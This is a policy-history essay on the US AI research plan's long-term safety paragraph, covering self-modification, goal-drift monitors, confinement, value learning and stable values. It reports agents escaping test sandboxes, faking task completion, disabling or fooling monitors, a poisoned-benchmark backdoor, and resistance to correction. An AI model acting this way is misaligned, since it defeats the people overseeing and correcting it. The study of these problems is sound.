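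The organisers had practical problems in mind. Their announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gives the example of an autonomous vehicle driving through roadworks on a rainy night. They also mentioned systems that change their behaviour through machine learning, and wrote that the main limit on using AI was now people's confidence that it would operate "in a safe and controlled manner". The opening of Strategy 4 has almost the same phrase, "safely and securely, in a controlled manner", which may echo the workshop or may simply have been going around OSTP. The announcement does not mention systems that rewrite their own software, so it does not help explain where the long-term safety paragraph came from.

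One attendee reported that most speakers discussed the reliability of systems already in use or close to it, and that many people there did not take long-term risk seriously. The attendee was looking out for remarks about the long term, so the real share of such remarks was probably even smaller than the account suggests. Felten thought a robot apocalypse was unlikely. Several speakers were more afraid that an accident would turn the public against AI, and Grotto compared such a reaction to the European backlash against genetically modified crops.

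Horvitz himself brought up superintelligence as the elephant in the room, to some amusement. He thought scientists should engage with the concerns of the public and of worried experts. Amodei saw the long-term dangers as extreme versions of ordinary accidents. He thought it was too early to work on them directly and recommended starting with the safety of current systems.

Mallah went furthest, arguing that even a slight mismatch between a system's values and people's could have very bad results, and that researchers should extend the verification of machine learning to self-modification. The second point is close to the plan's last item. But nobody asked about his talk in the panel that followed, and he spoke at the technical workshop, a day before Matheny and Launchbury were scheduled to appear. Unless they were in the audience, they could only have heard about his talk second-hand.

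Matheny said that AI systems would need verification, validation, security and control. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark organised both halves of their agenda under almost the same headings, with "validity" for "validation". Engineers use all of these words routinely, so the overlap may mean little. Still, it would be natural for someone who had recently read the agenda to divide the subject this way, and Matheny was then starting his work as co-chair.

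### How much a resemblance can prove

There is good evidence that the item on self-monitoring borrows from the article, because it shares unusual wording and several details with the article and cites it. But the drafter may not have worked from the article itself. Horvitz, who had co-written it, proposed "reflective analysis" in Pittsburgh on 27 June as a way to stop systems from short-circuiting their own rewards. The drafter could have picked up the idea from him or his slides and added the citation afterwards.

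The case for the other three items is weaker. Terms such as "value learning" were common among AI safety researchers by 2016, and someone who followed the field could have written the list from memory. Even a citation would not prove where the ideas came from, since people sometimes add references to text they have already written, and at least one entry in this footnote dates from well into the drafting.

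The possible sources are also not independent of one another. Dietterich and Horvitz gave feedback on the research agenda, wrote the article on concerns about AI, and spoke at the Carnegie Mellon workshop. Dewey co-wrote the agenda and wrote some of the value-learning work that Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed. The Future of Life Institute supported the agenda, sent Mallah to the workshop, and recommended the agenda in its public comment. An idea that appears in the literature, the comments and the workshop may therefore have reached all three from the same few people.

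The long-term safety paragraph does not mention research on systems that would not resist being switched off, although this was one of the better-known problems in the field and Bostrom, MIRI and the research agenda all called for work on it. The drafters may have thought that "control" elsewhere in Strategy 4 covered it, or they may have cut it for length. Either way, the omission suggests that they selected ideas from several of these documents rather than summarising any one of them.

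## What research did the paragraph call for?

The long-term safety paragraph called for research on monitoring self-modifying systems, confining them during evaluation, learning what users value, and keeping a system's values stable as it rewrites itself. All four problems remain open in 2026. Researchers have made the most practical progress on learning what users value, since companies now train AI systems partly on people's judgements. Proofs about self-modification have had the least practical effect, because they mostly concern idealised agents.

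### Software that rewrites itself

Nearly all machine learning changes software in some sense. A spam filter adjusts its internal numbers when users mark messages as junk, but the procedure for adjusting them stays as the programmers wrote it. The paragraph concerns "substantial software modifications" but does not define "substantial."

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes self-modification from ordinary learning more exactly. It describes an agent by its policy, the rule that selects an action given everything that has happened so far. Ordinary learning does not change the policy in this sense, because the rule already specifies how the agent will respond to each new experience. An agent modifies itself when one of its actions replaces its policy or its utility function, which scores outcomes and so represents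 the agent's goals. One of the paper's examples is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change would be beneficial.

Today's AI agents usually combine a language model with stored notes, instructions and tools, any of which may change. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) reserve the term recursive self-improvement for systems that also revise the procedure they use to improve. A coding assistant that saves a note about a mistake has changed itself, but it meets this standard only if it also rewrites its method for deciding which notes to save and keeps using the new method. A system can meet the standard even if people approve each change. Under the plan's looser definition, any substantial change that the software makes to itself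 would count.

Self-modification makes safety harder to establish because tests of one version may not apply to the next. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent edits both a second agent and its own editing procedure. The experimenters tampered with the benchmark that guided the edits, which led the editing agent to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on websites. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

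### Monitoring a system for changes in its goals

A system could pass every test before release and then, through many small rewrites, end up pursuing something its designers never intended. Self-monitoring is meant to catch this. A component called a monitor records what the system does, compares it with some reference, and raises an alarm or stops the system when the two differ too much.

Elsewhere in the 2016 plan, NITRD gave two examples of how to build a monitoring system: the Etzionis' two-tier design, which has a separate monitoring agent, and NASA's Inductive Monitoring System. Engineers developed the NASA system in 2003 because existing methods, which relied on models of the equipment, did not detect faults well enough. The new system relied on data instead. NASA used it on the space shuttle and the International Space Station. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing a version on a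 military transport plane and quickly recovered ten times that amount through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays.

Checking a system against its past behavior suits a valve, because a healthy valve should behave much the same from day to day. A self-improving system is supposed to change, so its monitor also needs some statement of what the designers wanted. Without one, the monitor cannot distinguish a better method from a worse goal.

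An email assistant whose designers gave it the goal of leaving no message unanswered might start deleting difficult messages. A monitor that counts unanswered messages would register this as consistent with the goal. A monitor trained on past behaviour would flag the deletions, but it would also flag a faster way of sorting mail. To stop the deletions and allow the faster sorting, the monitor needs a description of what the designers meant, which they failed to write down. The plan calls this difficulty goal misspecification.

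Researchers can at least measure drift from a sensible baseline. *SAHOO* (2026) presents a method that measures, at each cycle of self-improvement, how far a model has drifted from the initial model, not just from its predecessor. If an alarm sounds at 5% drift and each version moves another 2% in the same direction, comparing each version with the one before always gives 2%, so the alarm never sounds. Comparing it with the original gives about 6% by the third cycle, which triggers the alarm. But the method treats the original model as the standard, so any fault present at the start counts as normal.

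Test scores are an imperfect substitute for goals too. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied automatic checkers that accept or reject each update a system proposes. They constructed a series of updates that each raise the score on a test of limited length but lower the system's true performance. A checker that used only the scores would approve them all. The construction shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

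The monitor is also software, so a system that can rewrite itself may be able to rewrite the monitor. Pu and colleagues warn that changes to auditing or rollback procedures could undermine oversight. NITRD's two-tier design therefore helps only as long as the working agent cannot edit the monitoring agent.

In 2026 developers can monitor AI agents by reading their reasoning, which language models often write out in ordinary words as they work. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, wrote in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that the most advanced models relied on this reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring it was likely to work. METR found that monitoring systems in real use caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled.

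Agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to complete them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious actions to gain long-term power. Spotting a dishonest act during a task is easier than checking whether a system still has its designers' goals after many rewrites, which is what the drafters had in mind.

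### Confining a system during evaluation

Evaluators have to run a system before they know whether it is safe, so they need a place where it can do little harm. The paragraph called for "confinement strategies" that would prevent the "release" of systems during testing. "Release" could mean either an escape or a developer's decision to launch a product too early, and a secure test environment helps only with escapes.

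The older problem in computer security is how to keep a program from leaking its user's data. The computer scientist Butler Lampson described it in 1973 in "A Note on the Confinement Problem". A customer might want to use someone else's program, say to prepare a tax return, without the program passing the customer's data to the program's owner. Even if files and messages are blocked, a program can send signals through side effects, for example by varying how heavily it uses the computer while another program observes the load. Lampson called such routes covert channels.

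Confining an AI system has to prevent harmful actions as well as leaks. Evaluators typically run the system in a sandbox, cut off from other machines as far as the test allows. They give the system only the files and tools it needs, and record what it does.

A perfectly sealed system would be useless to evaluators, who must at least be able to read its answers. An answer might persuade someone to do something unwise or contain code that someone later runs elsewhere. Tests also need to be realistic. Evaluators will learn little about how an agent handles email if it has none, but each realistic feature may give the agent another connection to the outside.

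Self-modification adds a problem that Lampson did not have to consider. If a system rewrites itself after release, the version in use is no longer the one the evaluators tested. They would have to confine and test it again after every substantial change, or the developer would have to limit the changes the system could make. The paragraph's wording suggests a single period of evaluation followed by release, which suits self-modifying systems rather poorly.

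*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI agents left the environments in which developers were testing them. The report followed an investigation of one case by METR and the safety group Redwood Research. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (The Decoder, 2026) describes incidents at more than one company. METR wanted companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with the help of independent researchers.

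These agents were far from superintelligent, and Sotala and Yampolskiy had seen some hope of confining such systems in their survey. The incidents of 2026 are therefore evidence against confinement in the cases where people had expected it to be most useful. A better-built environment might still have held the same agents, so the incidents don't show that confinement is hopeless.

### Learning what users value

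It's hard to write down everything a person wants from a machine, so in value learning the machine infers people's preferences. The best-known approach is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which scores outcomes, and learns to behave in ways that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and works back to the reward function that would explain it.

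Suppose a navigation assistant is trying to learn whether its user values speed or quiet. Route A is fast and noisy, and route B is slow and quiet. The table gives the utility, or benefit, of each route to each kind of user.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| User who values speed | 2 | 0 |
| User who values quiet | 0 | 1 |

The assistant begins by giving each possibility a probability of 0.5. It also needs a model of how people choose. In one common model, the probability that someone picks an option is proportional to exp(utility), or e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the utility. In this model, people usually choose the option they prefer but sometimes make mistakes, and they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

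The user now chooses route A, and the assistant updates its estimate as follows:

- A user who values speed would choose A with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88.
- A user who values quiet would choose A with probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1)) = 1 / 3.72, or about 0.27.
- By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user values speed is now (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27), or about 0.77.
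- If the user chooses A again, the same calculation, starting from 0.77, gives about 0.91.

Now suppose that route B was closed on both days and the assistant did not know. Either kind of user would have taken route A, so the choices provide no evidence about the user's preferences and the correct estimate is still 0.5. But the assistant's estimate is 0.91, and collecting more data would only raise it, to above 0.99 after five trips.

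The mistake also affects whether the assistant decides to ask the user. If it doesn't ask, it will take route A once B reopens, because A has the higher expected utility at either estimate. At a probability of 0.5, asking is worth 0.5 units of utility on average, because half the time the user values quiet and would gain 1 unit. At 0.91, asking seems worth less than 0.1 units. If a question annoys the user enough to lose 0.2 units, an assistant with the correct estimate would ask, but this one would not.

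*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) analyses what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. It classifies these errors and shows that they can lead a robot to quite different conclusions about the reward. Some kinds neither help nor harm on average, so a designer would want to know which kind a robot is likely to make.

#### Making it a joint task

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two further problems with learning from observation. One is that the robot might adopt the human's reward function as its own. A robot that watches someone in the morning may correctly infer that the person wants coffee, but it should not want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

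The other problem is that efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. Someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee will not show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot has been on the hotplate too long. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts optimally, or nearly so, as if the robot were not there, so it leaves no room for explanation, questions or supervised practice.

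They treated value learning as a game between a human and a robot. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and rules for how actions change the world. It also has a reward function that depends on a parameter θ, which represents the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot knows only how likely each possible value of θ is. Both receive the same reward, which gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

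In one of their examples, a human and a robot make paperclips, each worth θ, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The robot watches the human make two items, then chooses between making 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

If the human ignores the robot, the best choice is two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth only 45.9 to the human. If the human had made one of each, worth 1.00, the robot would have inferred that θ was about 0.5 and made 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02, the human would have gained about 4. Choosing a more informative demonstration works even with a robot that expects people to ignore it, so designers should expect users to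 depart from perfect demonstrations to communicate better.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task. The robot learned little from an expert's efficient route except where the highest reward was. It learned more about the whole map from a demonstration that visited both areas of high reward.

Computing the best joint strategy takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed how to turn the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see everything (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP), but this planner has to consider what the human would do under every possible value of θ. With three human actions and ten possible values, one step already has 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik,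 Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human has full information to reduce the work by an exponential factor, and also relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. In the paper's larger problems, the human still taught and the robot interpreted the behaviour as teaching.

#### From demonstrations to comparisons

A different method has had more influence on current AI products. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains how it works. A program produces examples of behaviour, people choose the one they prefer from pairs of short segments, and a second program fits a reward function to their choices. The first program then trains on that function, and the cycle repeats. People don't have to demonstrate the task, which helps when they can recognise a good result but not produce one. Chatbot developers later adopted this approach under the name reinforcement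 learning from human feedback.

The fitted function, or reward model, is only an estimate of what people like. Developers also use reward models to decide whether to accept an update to an AI agent. Moser and colleagues describe a now routine failure in which the source of the updates can predict the reward model's decisions, and so can produce updates that score well without being better. Learned values also may not last. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that further training on harmless data, or an agent's accumulated experience, can weaken its safety.

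The drafters asked for systems that could infer people's values, goals or intentions. They did not mention getting a system to act on what it has inferred, which now seems to be the harder part. METR's findings on deception suggest that the problem has shifted in this way since 2016, because an agent that makes an unfinished task look finished presumably has some idea of what the user wanted.

### Values that survive self-modification

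Last, the paragraph called for value frameworks "provably resistant to self-modification". The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable system would keep its goals without any special design. His reasoning was that an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions pursue it too, so it has a reason not to change that goal.

Everitt and colleagues found that the argument holds only under certain conditions. In their example, a general AI plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. The AI discovers a bug that would let it replace its goal with one that gives everything the maximum score, and they ask whether it will do so.

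The answer depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Suppose each later reward counts for 10% less than the one before, so a steady reward of r per move is worth r / (1 − 0.9), or 10r, in total. Suppose also that the agent would average 0.6 per move if it kept its goal and 0.1 if it stopped caring about chess. The table uses these made-up numbers to illustrate the three methods that Everitt and colleagues studied.

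| How the agent evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic: by its present goal, taking into account how the change would affect its play | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |
| Hedonistic: by whatever goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 | Replaces the goal |
| Ignorant: by its present goal, without realising that its play would change | 6 | 6 | Either |

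Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will make only harmless changes to itself. It may speed up its code, for example, but its later choices will remain optimal by its original goal. Their proof covers every optimal policy. An earlier proof by Bill Hibbard showed only that an optimal policy without self-modification exists, so the agent might still choose a different policy that scores equally well.

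The proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to report false wins, since that would change the evidence the agent receives without changing its goal.

Even when the proof applies, stable goals have drawbacks. If the designers specified the goal badly and later try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. It may also stop learning people's values. Suppose the navigation assistant's goal is to take fast routes, and learning about its user would change that goal to taking quiet ones. The change would be a loss by the standard of its present goal, so the assistant has a reason to switch off the learning.

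Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' treatment of the coffee problem suggests a way around this. If the assistant's goal is always to give the user the route they prefer, then learning their preferences helps it meet that goal. But the assistant would then also have a reason to protect its method of learning, including any mistakes in it.

#### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

An agent in the chess example can work out the consequences of a change before making it, but a real system might have to judge a successor too complicated to predict in detail. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents with similar goals. The paper called these "tiling agents" because the pattern repeats like tiles.

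MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why they used mathematical proof for this rather than ordinary testing. If each modification carries a separate 1% risk of catastrophic error, the chance of making 100 modifications safely is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A proof has no such separate risk at each step if its axioms are true.

The difficulty arises as follows:

1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe.
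2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system T.
3. It cannot predict each of the successor's actions, so it needs a general argument: the successor will act only when T proves an action safe, and therefore its actions will be safe.
4. That argument assumes that whatever T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T can already prove.

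So the agent cannot trust the successor's proofs in general. It would have to check each of the successor's actions, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. It could approve a successor that relied on a weaker formal system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid the obstacle in some cases, but left the main problem open for agents that reason with probabilities.

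When Yudkowsky posted the paper online, one reader objected that there were so many possible designs for advanced AI that work on this one was unlikely to be relevant, and that it would be better to wait until the likely design was clearer. Yudkowsky replied that research has to start somewhere. He argued that someone who couldn't explain how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power would have no hope of building a chess program that worked with limited computing power.

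The reader was right about the design. The leading AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks and do not act on formal proofs. Yudkowsky had never expected them to, and wrote that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He argued that a simple version of the problem would help researchers see what was missing.

#### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) studied agents that reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong had observed that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to such agents. They sketched proofs that certain agents using updateless decision theory would have no reason to prefer modifying themselves. This theory recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning the details of its situation.

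The proofs need strong assumptions. For example, an agent might have to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it decides each press separately and expects to press red the other time, it will press red. It would do better if it could modify itself to choose both presses together. Demski and colleagues had to assume that such coordination problems do not arise for agents of this type, and called one version of the assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They wrote that theorems of this kind were still far from offering significant practical advice.

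Moser and colleagues proved a more general limit. No automatic checker can reach a verdict on every update, accepting all real improvements and rejecting everything else. For any such checker, they construct an update that runs the checker on the update itself. The update then gives the wrong output if the checker accepts it and the right output if the checker rejects it, so the verdict is wrong either way. Checkers that use randomness and are wrong at most a third of the time are impossible for the same reason.

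Guarantees are possible again if the tests have a fixed length and the number of candidate updates is known and finite. A program can then test every candidate and is certain to find an improvement if one exists. But "improvement" here means a higher test score, which may accompany worse performance, as in the series of deceptive updates.

These results rule out a checker that judges every possible program without error in either direction, but they don't rule out something like what the drafters wanted. A very cautious checker could reject any change it was unable to prove safe, though it would also reject many good ones. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the limits from computability theory and Löb's theorem as bounds on self-improvement, not as proof that it cannot happen.

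Experiments have not made up for the lack of proofs. In the research Pu and colleagues surveyed, researchers testing systems that reuse their own improved procedures examined gains in ability more directly than whether safety constraints survived and people could still intervene.

### How the premise compares with AI research in 2026

The drafters wrote that AI systems "may eventually" make substantial changes to their own software, and by 2026 some did. Moser and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which an AI agent proposes a change to itself, such as a code patch, a rewritten prompt or a new version of its model, and the change takes effect only if it passes an automatic check. The system Hyperagents could also edit the procedure it used to change itself.

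A project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Grant Program* described self-improvement more broadly, as agents doing AI research. In such research, a model may write code that helps train a different model, while people choose the projects and review the results.

This process falls between the paragraph's two categories, changes by the software itself and changes by human programmers. The four research topics are relevant to it, but monitoring would have to cover many models and the people who work with them, because a monitor inside one program that watches only that program would miss most of the important changes.

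The drafters left out research on systems that accept correction or shutdown. This omission matters because, as Everitt and colleagues' results show, an agent that successfully protects its goals will also protect any mistakes in them. Progress on provably stable values could leave designers worse off without progress on correction.

The drafters also did not address whose values a system should follow. They wanted monitors to enforce designers' goals and value learning to discover users' goals, but these goals can conflict. For example, a shop might design an assistant to sell its own products, while the customer wants the lowest price anywhere. Users also disagree with one another, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of several people with competing objectives for later research.

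Finally, the paragraph doesn't cover how to find out what goals a system has acquired through training. The drafters knew that learning could produce unpredictable behaviour, but a monitor that compares behaviour with the designers' original goals can only detect a mismatch, not explain it. When METR called for investigations of the 2026 incidents, it wanted to know what "motives" had led the agents to misbehave, and how their training and the conditions they worked in had produced those motives.

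## How did the priority survive the 2019 update?

The long-term safety paragraph survived the change of administration because the officials who revised the plan kept nearly all of the 2016 text and added their own material in separate boxes. They had asked the public whether any of the seven strategies needed changing, and reported that nobody wanted to remove one. Most of their additions on safety are about attacks on AI systems. But they also called for containment methods that would keep pace with AI systems' growing capability, so the update addressed more powerful future AI in its new material as well as in the 2016 paragraph.

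### Who revised the plan

The White House chartered the Select Committee on AI in May 2018, the same month it held a summit on AI for American industry. Three officials chaired the committee, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018): Michael Kratsios of the White House, France Córdova, who directed the National Science Foundation, and Steven Walker, who directed DARPA. The main steps were these:

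- 10 May 2018: The White House charters the committee.
- 27 June: The committee and OSTP approve a new working group on AI research.
- August: The administration directs the committee to refresh the 2016 plan.
- 26 September to 26 October: NITRD collects public comments.
- 30 November: The committee discusses a summary of the comments and gives guidance to the drafters.
- 11 February 2019: President Trump signs the executive order on AI.
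- 21 June 2019: Kratsios issues the update with a covering letter.

NITRD presented the working group as carrying out the 2016 plan's first recommendation, which was to develop a framework for identifying research opportunities and coordinating the agencies' spending. It named Henry Kautz of the National Science Foundation and Jeff Alstott of IARPA as the group's co-chairs. By November the group was responsible for drafting the new plan and working out how to track what agencies did about it. The group sat under the machine learning subcommittee that Felten and Garris had chaired in 2016. According to Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018), the subcommittee was now the Select Committee's operations and implementation arm.

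Several people who had worked on the first plan were still involved. *Developing a 20-Year AI Research Roadmap for the US* (Gil, Selman and colleagues, 2019), a set of slides for a meeting of AI researchers, showed who was leading federal work on AI that January. Lynne Parker, co-chair of the 2016 task force, was now assistant director for AI at OSTP. She had succeeded James Kurose, who had signed the letter at the front of the 2016 plan and now co-chaired the machine learning subcommittee. Kautz held Parker's old job as head of the foundation's Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, and Alstott worked at the agency that Jason Matheny had directed when he co-chaired the task force. The comments went to Faisal D'Souza, who had been the task force's technical coordinator.

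So the new administration left much of the revision to officials who knew the original well, some of whom had reason to favor it. Four days after the November meeting, Parker said that the administration was "very pleased with the gist" of the 2016 plan. Federal News Network reported her as saying that the feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and that "we don't really need to overhaul the plan". She did think that growing industry investment made it more important to spend federal money on problems the market would not solve. That was already the rationale for the 2016 plan, and it applies to long-term safety research as much as to the plan's other priorities. But Parker was speaking about the plan as a whole, and the report of her remarks does not mention long-term safety.

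### What the public was asked, and what it answered

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018) gave people a month to submit responses of up to ten pages. It invited suggestions for the "addition, removal, or modification of strategic aims" and listed the seven strategies by title, but not the research areas within them. A reader would have had to turn to the end of Strategy 4 in the 2016 plan to learn that the plan included long-term safety.

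OSTP's 2016 request for information encouraged comments on this subject more than the 2018 request did. Its list of topics, which MIRI quoted, included "the safety and control issues for AI". The 2018 request drew nearly 50 responses, less than a third of the 2016 total, and NITRD's *AI RFI Responses 2018* lists 46.

In the introduction to the 2019 update, the National Science and Technology Council reported that several respondents from the public and government had reaffirmed each of the seven strategies, "with no calls to remove any one strategy". In the executive summary, it made the broader claim that the feedback had affirmed the continued relevance of "each part" of the 2016 plan. The comments better support the narrower claim. Someone who supported Strategy 4 because hospitals need protection from hackers endorsed the strategy but expressed no view on software that rewrites itself.

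A staff review indicates how thin some of the support was. *Trends in Responses to the RFI on the Update to the 2016* (2020) comes from the files of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and national security. The review has notes on 42 responses, and those on the American Medical Association and the National Center for Atmospheric Research largely repeat the titles of the strategies. Safety, long-term or otherwise, is not among the nine prominent themes the review lists, which include biased data, the AI workforce, faster adoption of AI and a larger focus on ethics.

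#### The scientific societies

AAAI, the field's main scientific society, gave the fullest discussion of safety. It wrote that research was "urgently needed" to make AI methods safer, and asked the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering (AAAI, 2018). It also suggested using AI to watch other AI systems for dangerous behaviour and shut them down safely.

Much of AAAI's 2018 response repeated its 2016 comments, including the phrase "false perceptions of threat". It still described Nick Bostrom's four-year-old book as "recent". AAAI seems to have carried over its old text, much as the government was about to do with the plan.

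Elsewhere in its response, AAAI discussed a problem similar to the one in the long-term safety paragraph, though it did not comment on the paragraph itself. It wrote that AI systems keep learning after their release and that researchers need ways to ensure that these changes respect safety constraints. It thought formal verification might help but had limits for software that adapts, plans and learns, and that self-monitoring might be essential. AAAI therefore had independent reasons to support the first of the plan's four research topics (self-monitoring) and some doubts about the approach behind the last (proofs that values will survive self-modification).

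Other computing organisations kept to more general points. The Computing Community Consortium, which helps computer scientists agree on research directions, asked for sustained support for fundamental research and described the roadmap that Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman were preparing. The Computing Research Association's *CCC Response to NITRD “RFI on Update to the National Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a summary of the consortium's comments, does not mention long-term safety. AAAI, ACM, CRA and SIAM's *Joint Society Response* (2018) does not mention it either. The four societies, which together represented more than 100,000 computing professionals, endorsed the consortium's comments and broadly supported the revision.

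#### Think tanks, companies and safety organisations

The Center for Data Innovation (2018), the think tank that hosted Parker's talk that December, went through the plan strategy by strategy. Under Strategy 4, it wrote only about cybersecurity. It wanted more research on how attackers and defenders could use AI, and it asked NITRD to coordinate the AI plan with the government's cybersecurity plan.

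Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center had made fun of doomsday scenarios in 2016, but his *Request for Information Response* (2018) did not ask for the paragraph's removal and called the plan "a commendable step forward". According to NSCAI, his main request was for an eighth strategy on legal and regulatory barriers to AI. The government did add an eighth strategy, but it covered partnerships with industry and universities.

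OpenAI made the most direct request for safety research. Jack Clark submitted its response, from which NSCAI recorded three recommendations: prioritize investment in AI safety research, invest in AI talent, and pay attention to "dual use" (technology with both beneficial and harmful or military applications) when measuring progress in AI. NSCAI did not record whether OpenAI meant present-day safety, long-term safety or both. Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, had argued for the very long term in 2016, so both is a reasonable guess.

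The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted those who run an AI system to be obliged to terminate it if people could no longer control it. This comes close to the problem of shutdown, which the 2016 plan had left out of its paragraph on long-term safety. But the update covered only research, not the duties of operators.

The groups whose ideas had most likely shaped the paragraph did not write in to defend it. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, both of which had commented in 2016, are missing from NITRD's list, as is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley that works on value alignment. The Center did answer a NIST request about AI standards the following year, so it was willing to take part in exercises like this one. Perhaps these organisations missed the notice, or saw seven broad strategies and no question about safety, and decided that they had nothing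 to object to.

### How the drafters combined old and new text

The 2019 update begins each of the seven original strategies with a shaded box of new material. Below the box, it reprints the 2016 wording, which it describes as still providing important context, and warns that "some of the original details may have become out of date".

The 2019 update keeps the long-term safety paragraph at the end of Strategy 4, with the same heading, the same two sentences, and the same four research topics in the same order. The introductory sentence earlier in the strategy still has a footnote citing the same four works on AI safety, the latest from 2016. Just above the paragraph, the update still describes DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held in the summer of 2016, as a "recent example".

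In a footnote on the same page, someone added that the government's cybersecurity research plan "is being updated in 2019". This suggests that an editor at least went through the references and saw no need to change the paragraph.

Two other small changes made safety a little more visible. The contents page now lists the research areas under every strategy, so "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment" appears near the front of the document. This was probably a layout change rather than an effort to highlight safety. The executive summary also adds the word "safe" to the aim of Strategy 4.

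The 2019 update reprinted one of the 2016 plan's research areas despite a direct objection from the Center for Data Innovation. The passage, in Strategy 3, called for fairness, transparency and accountability "by design". The Center objected that this put the burden on developers, although the organisations that use an AI system make the most important decisions about its effects. It wanted the plan to encourage research on "algorithmic accountability" instead, meaning controls that let those organisations check that a system works as they intend and correct harmful results. The objection may still have influenced new text in the update, because the box added to Strategy 4 warns that talk of safety "by design" could give the false impression that only designers need to worry about it.

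### The new text on safety

The Strategy 4 box begins by saying that researchers had learned more since 2016 about how someone could make a system "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing", but that technical solutions remained elusive. It gives one example of each kind of failure.

*Adversarial examples* are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a system misreads them. Small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a program scores a picture by multiplying each of 1,000 pixel values by a weight of +1 or −1 and adding the results, and reports a turtle if the total is above zero. A picture of a turtle scores 6. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the total falls by 10, to −4, and the program no longer reports a turtle. Real image classifiers are far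 more complicated, but small changes can add up in them too.

In *data poisoning*, an attacker corrupts the data a system trains on so that the system learns the wrong thing. For example, spammers might open thousands of email accounts and mark their own messages as legitimate to mislead a filter that learns from users' reports.

In *model inversion*, an attacker uses a trained model's answers to work out private facts about its training data. For example, an attacker could adjust an image little by little until a face recognition system is confident that it shows a particular person. The result may be a recognisable likeness of someone whose photographs were in the training data.

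In all three cases the danger comes from an outsider, whereas the long-term safety paragraph deals with a system that goes wrong through its own changes. The two problems overlap somewhat, since a system that learns people's values from their behaviour will learn the wrong values if someone feeds it faked behaviour. But most of the box belongs with the older plan's paragraph on security, and so do the IARPA and DARPA programmes listed beside it.

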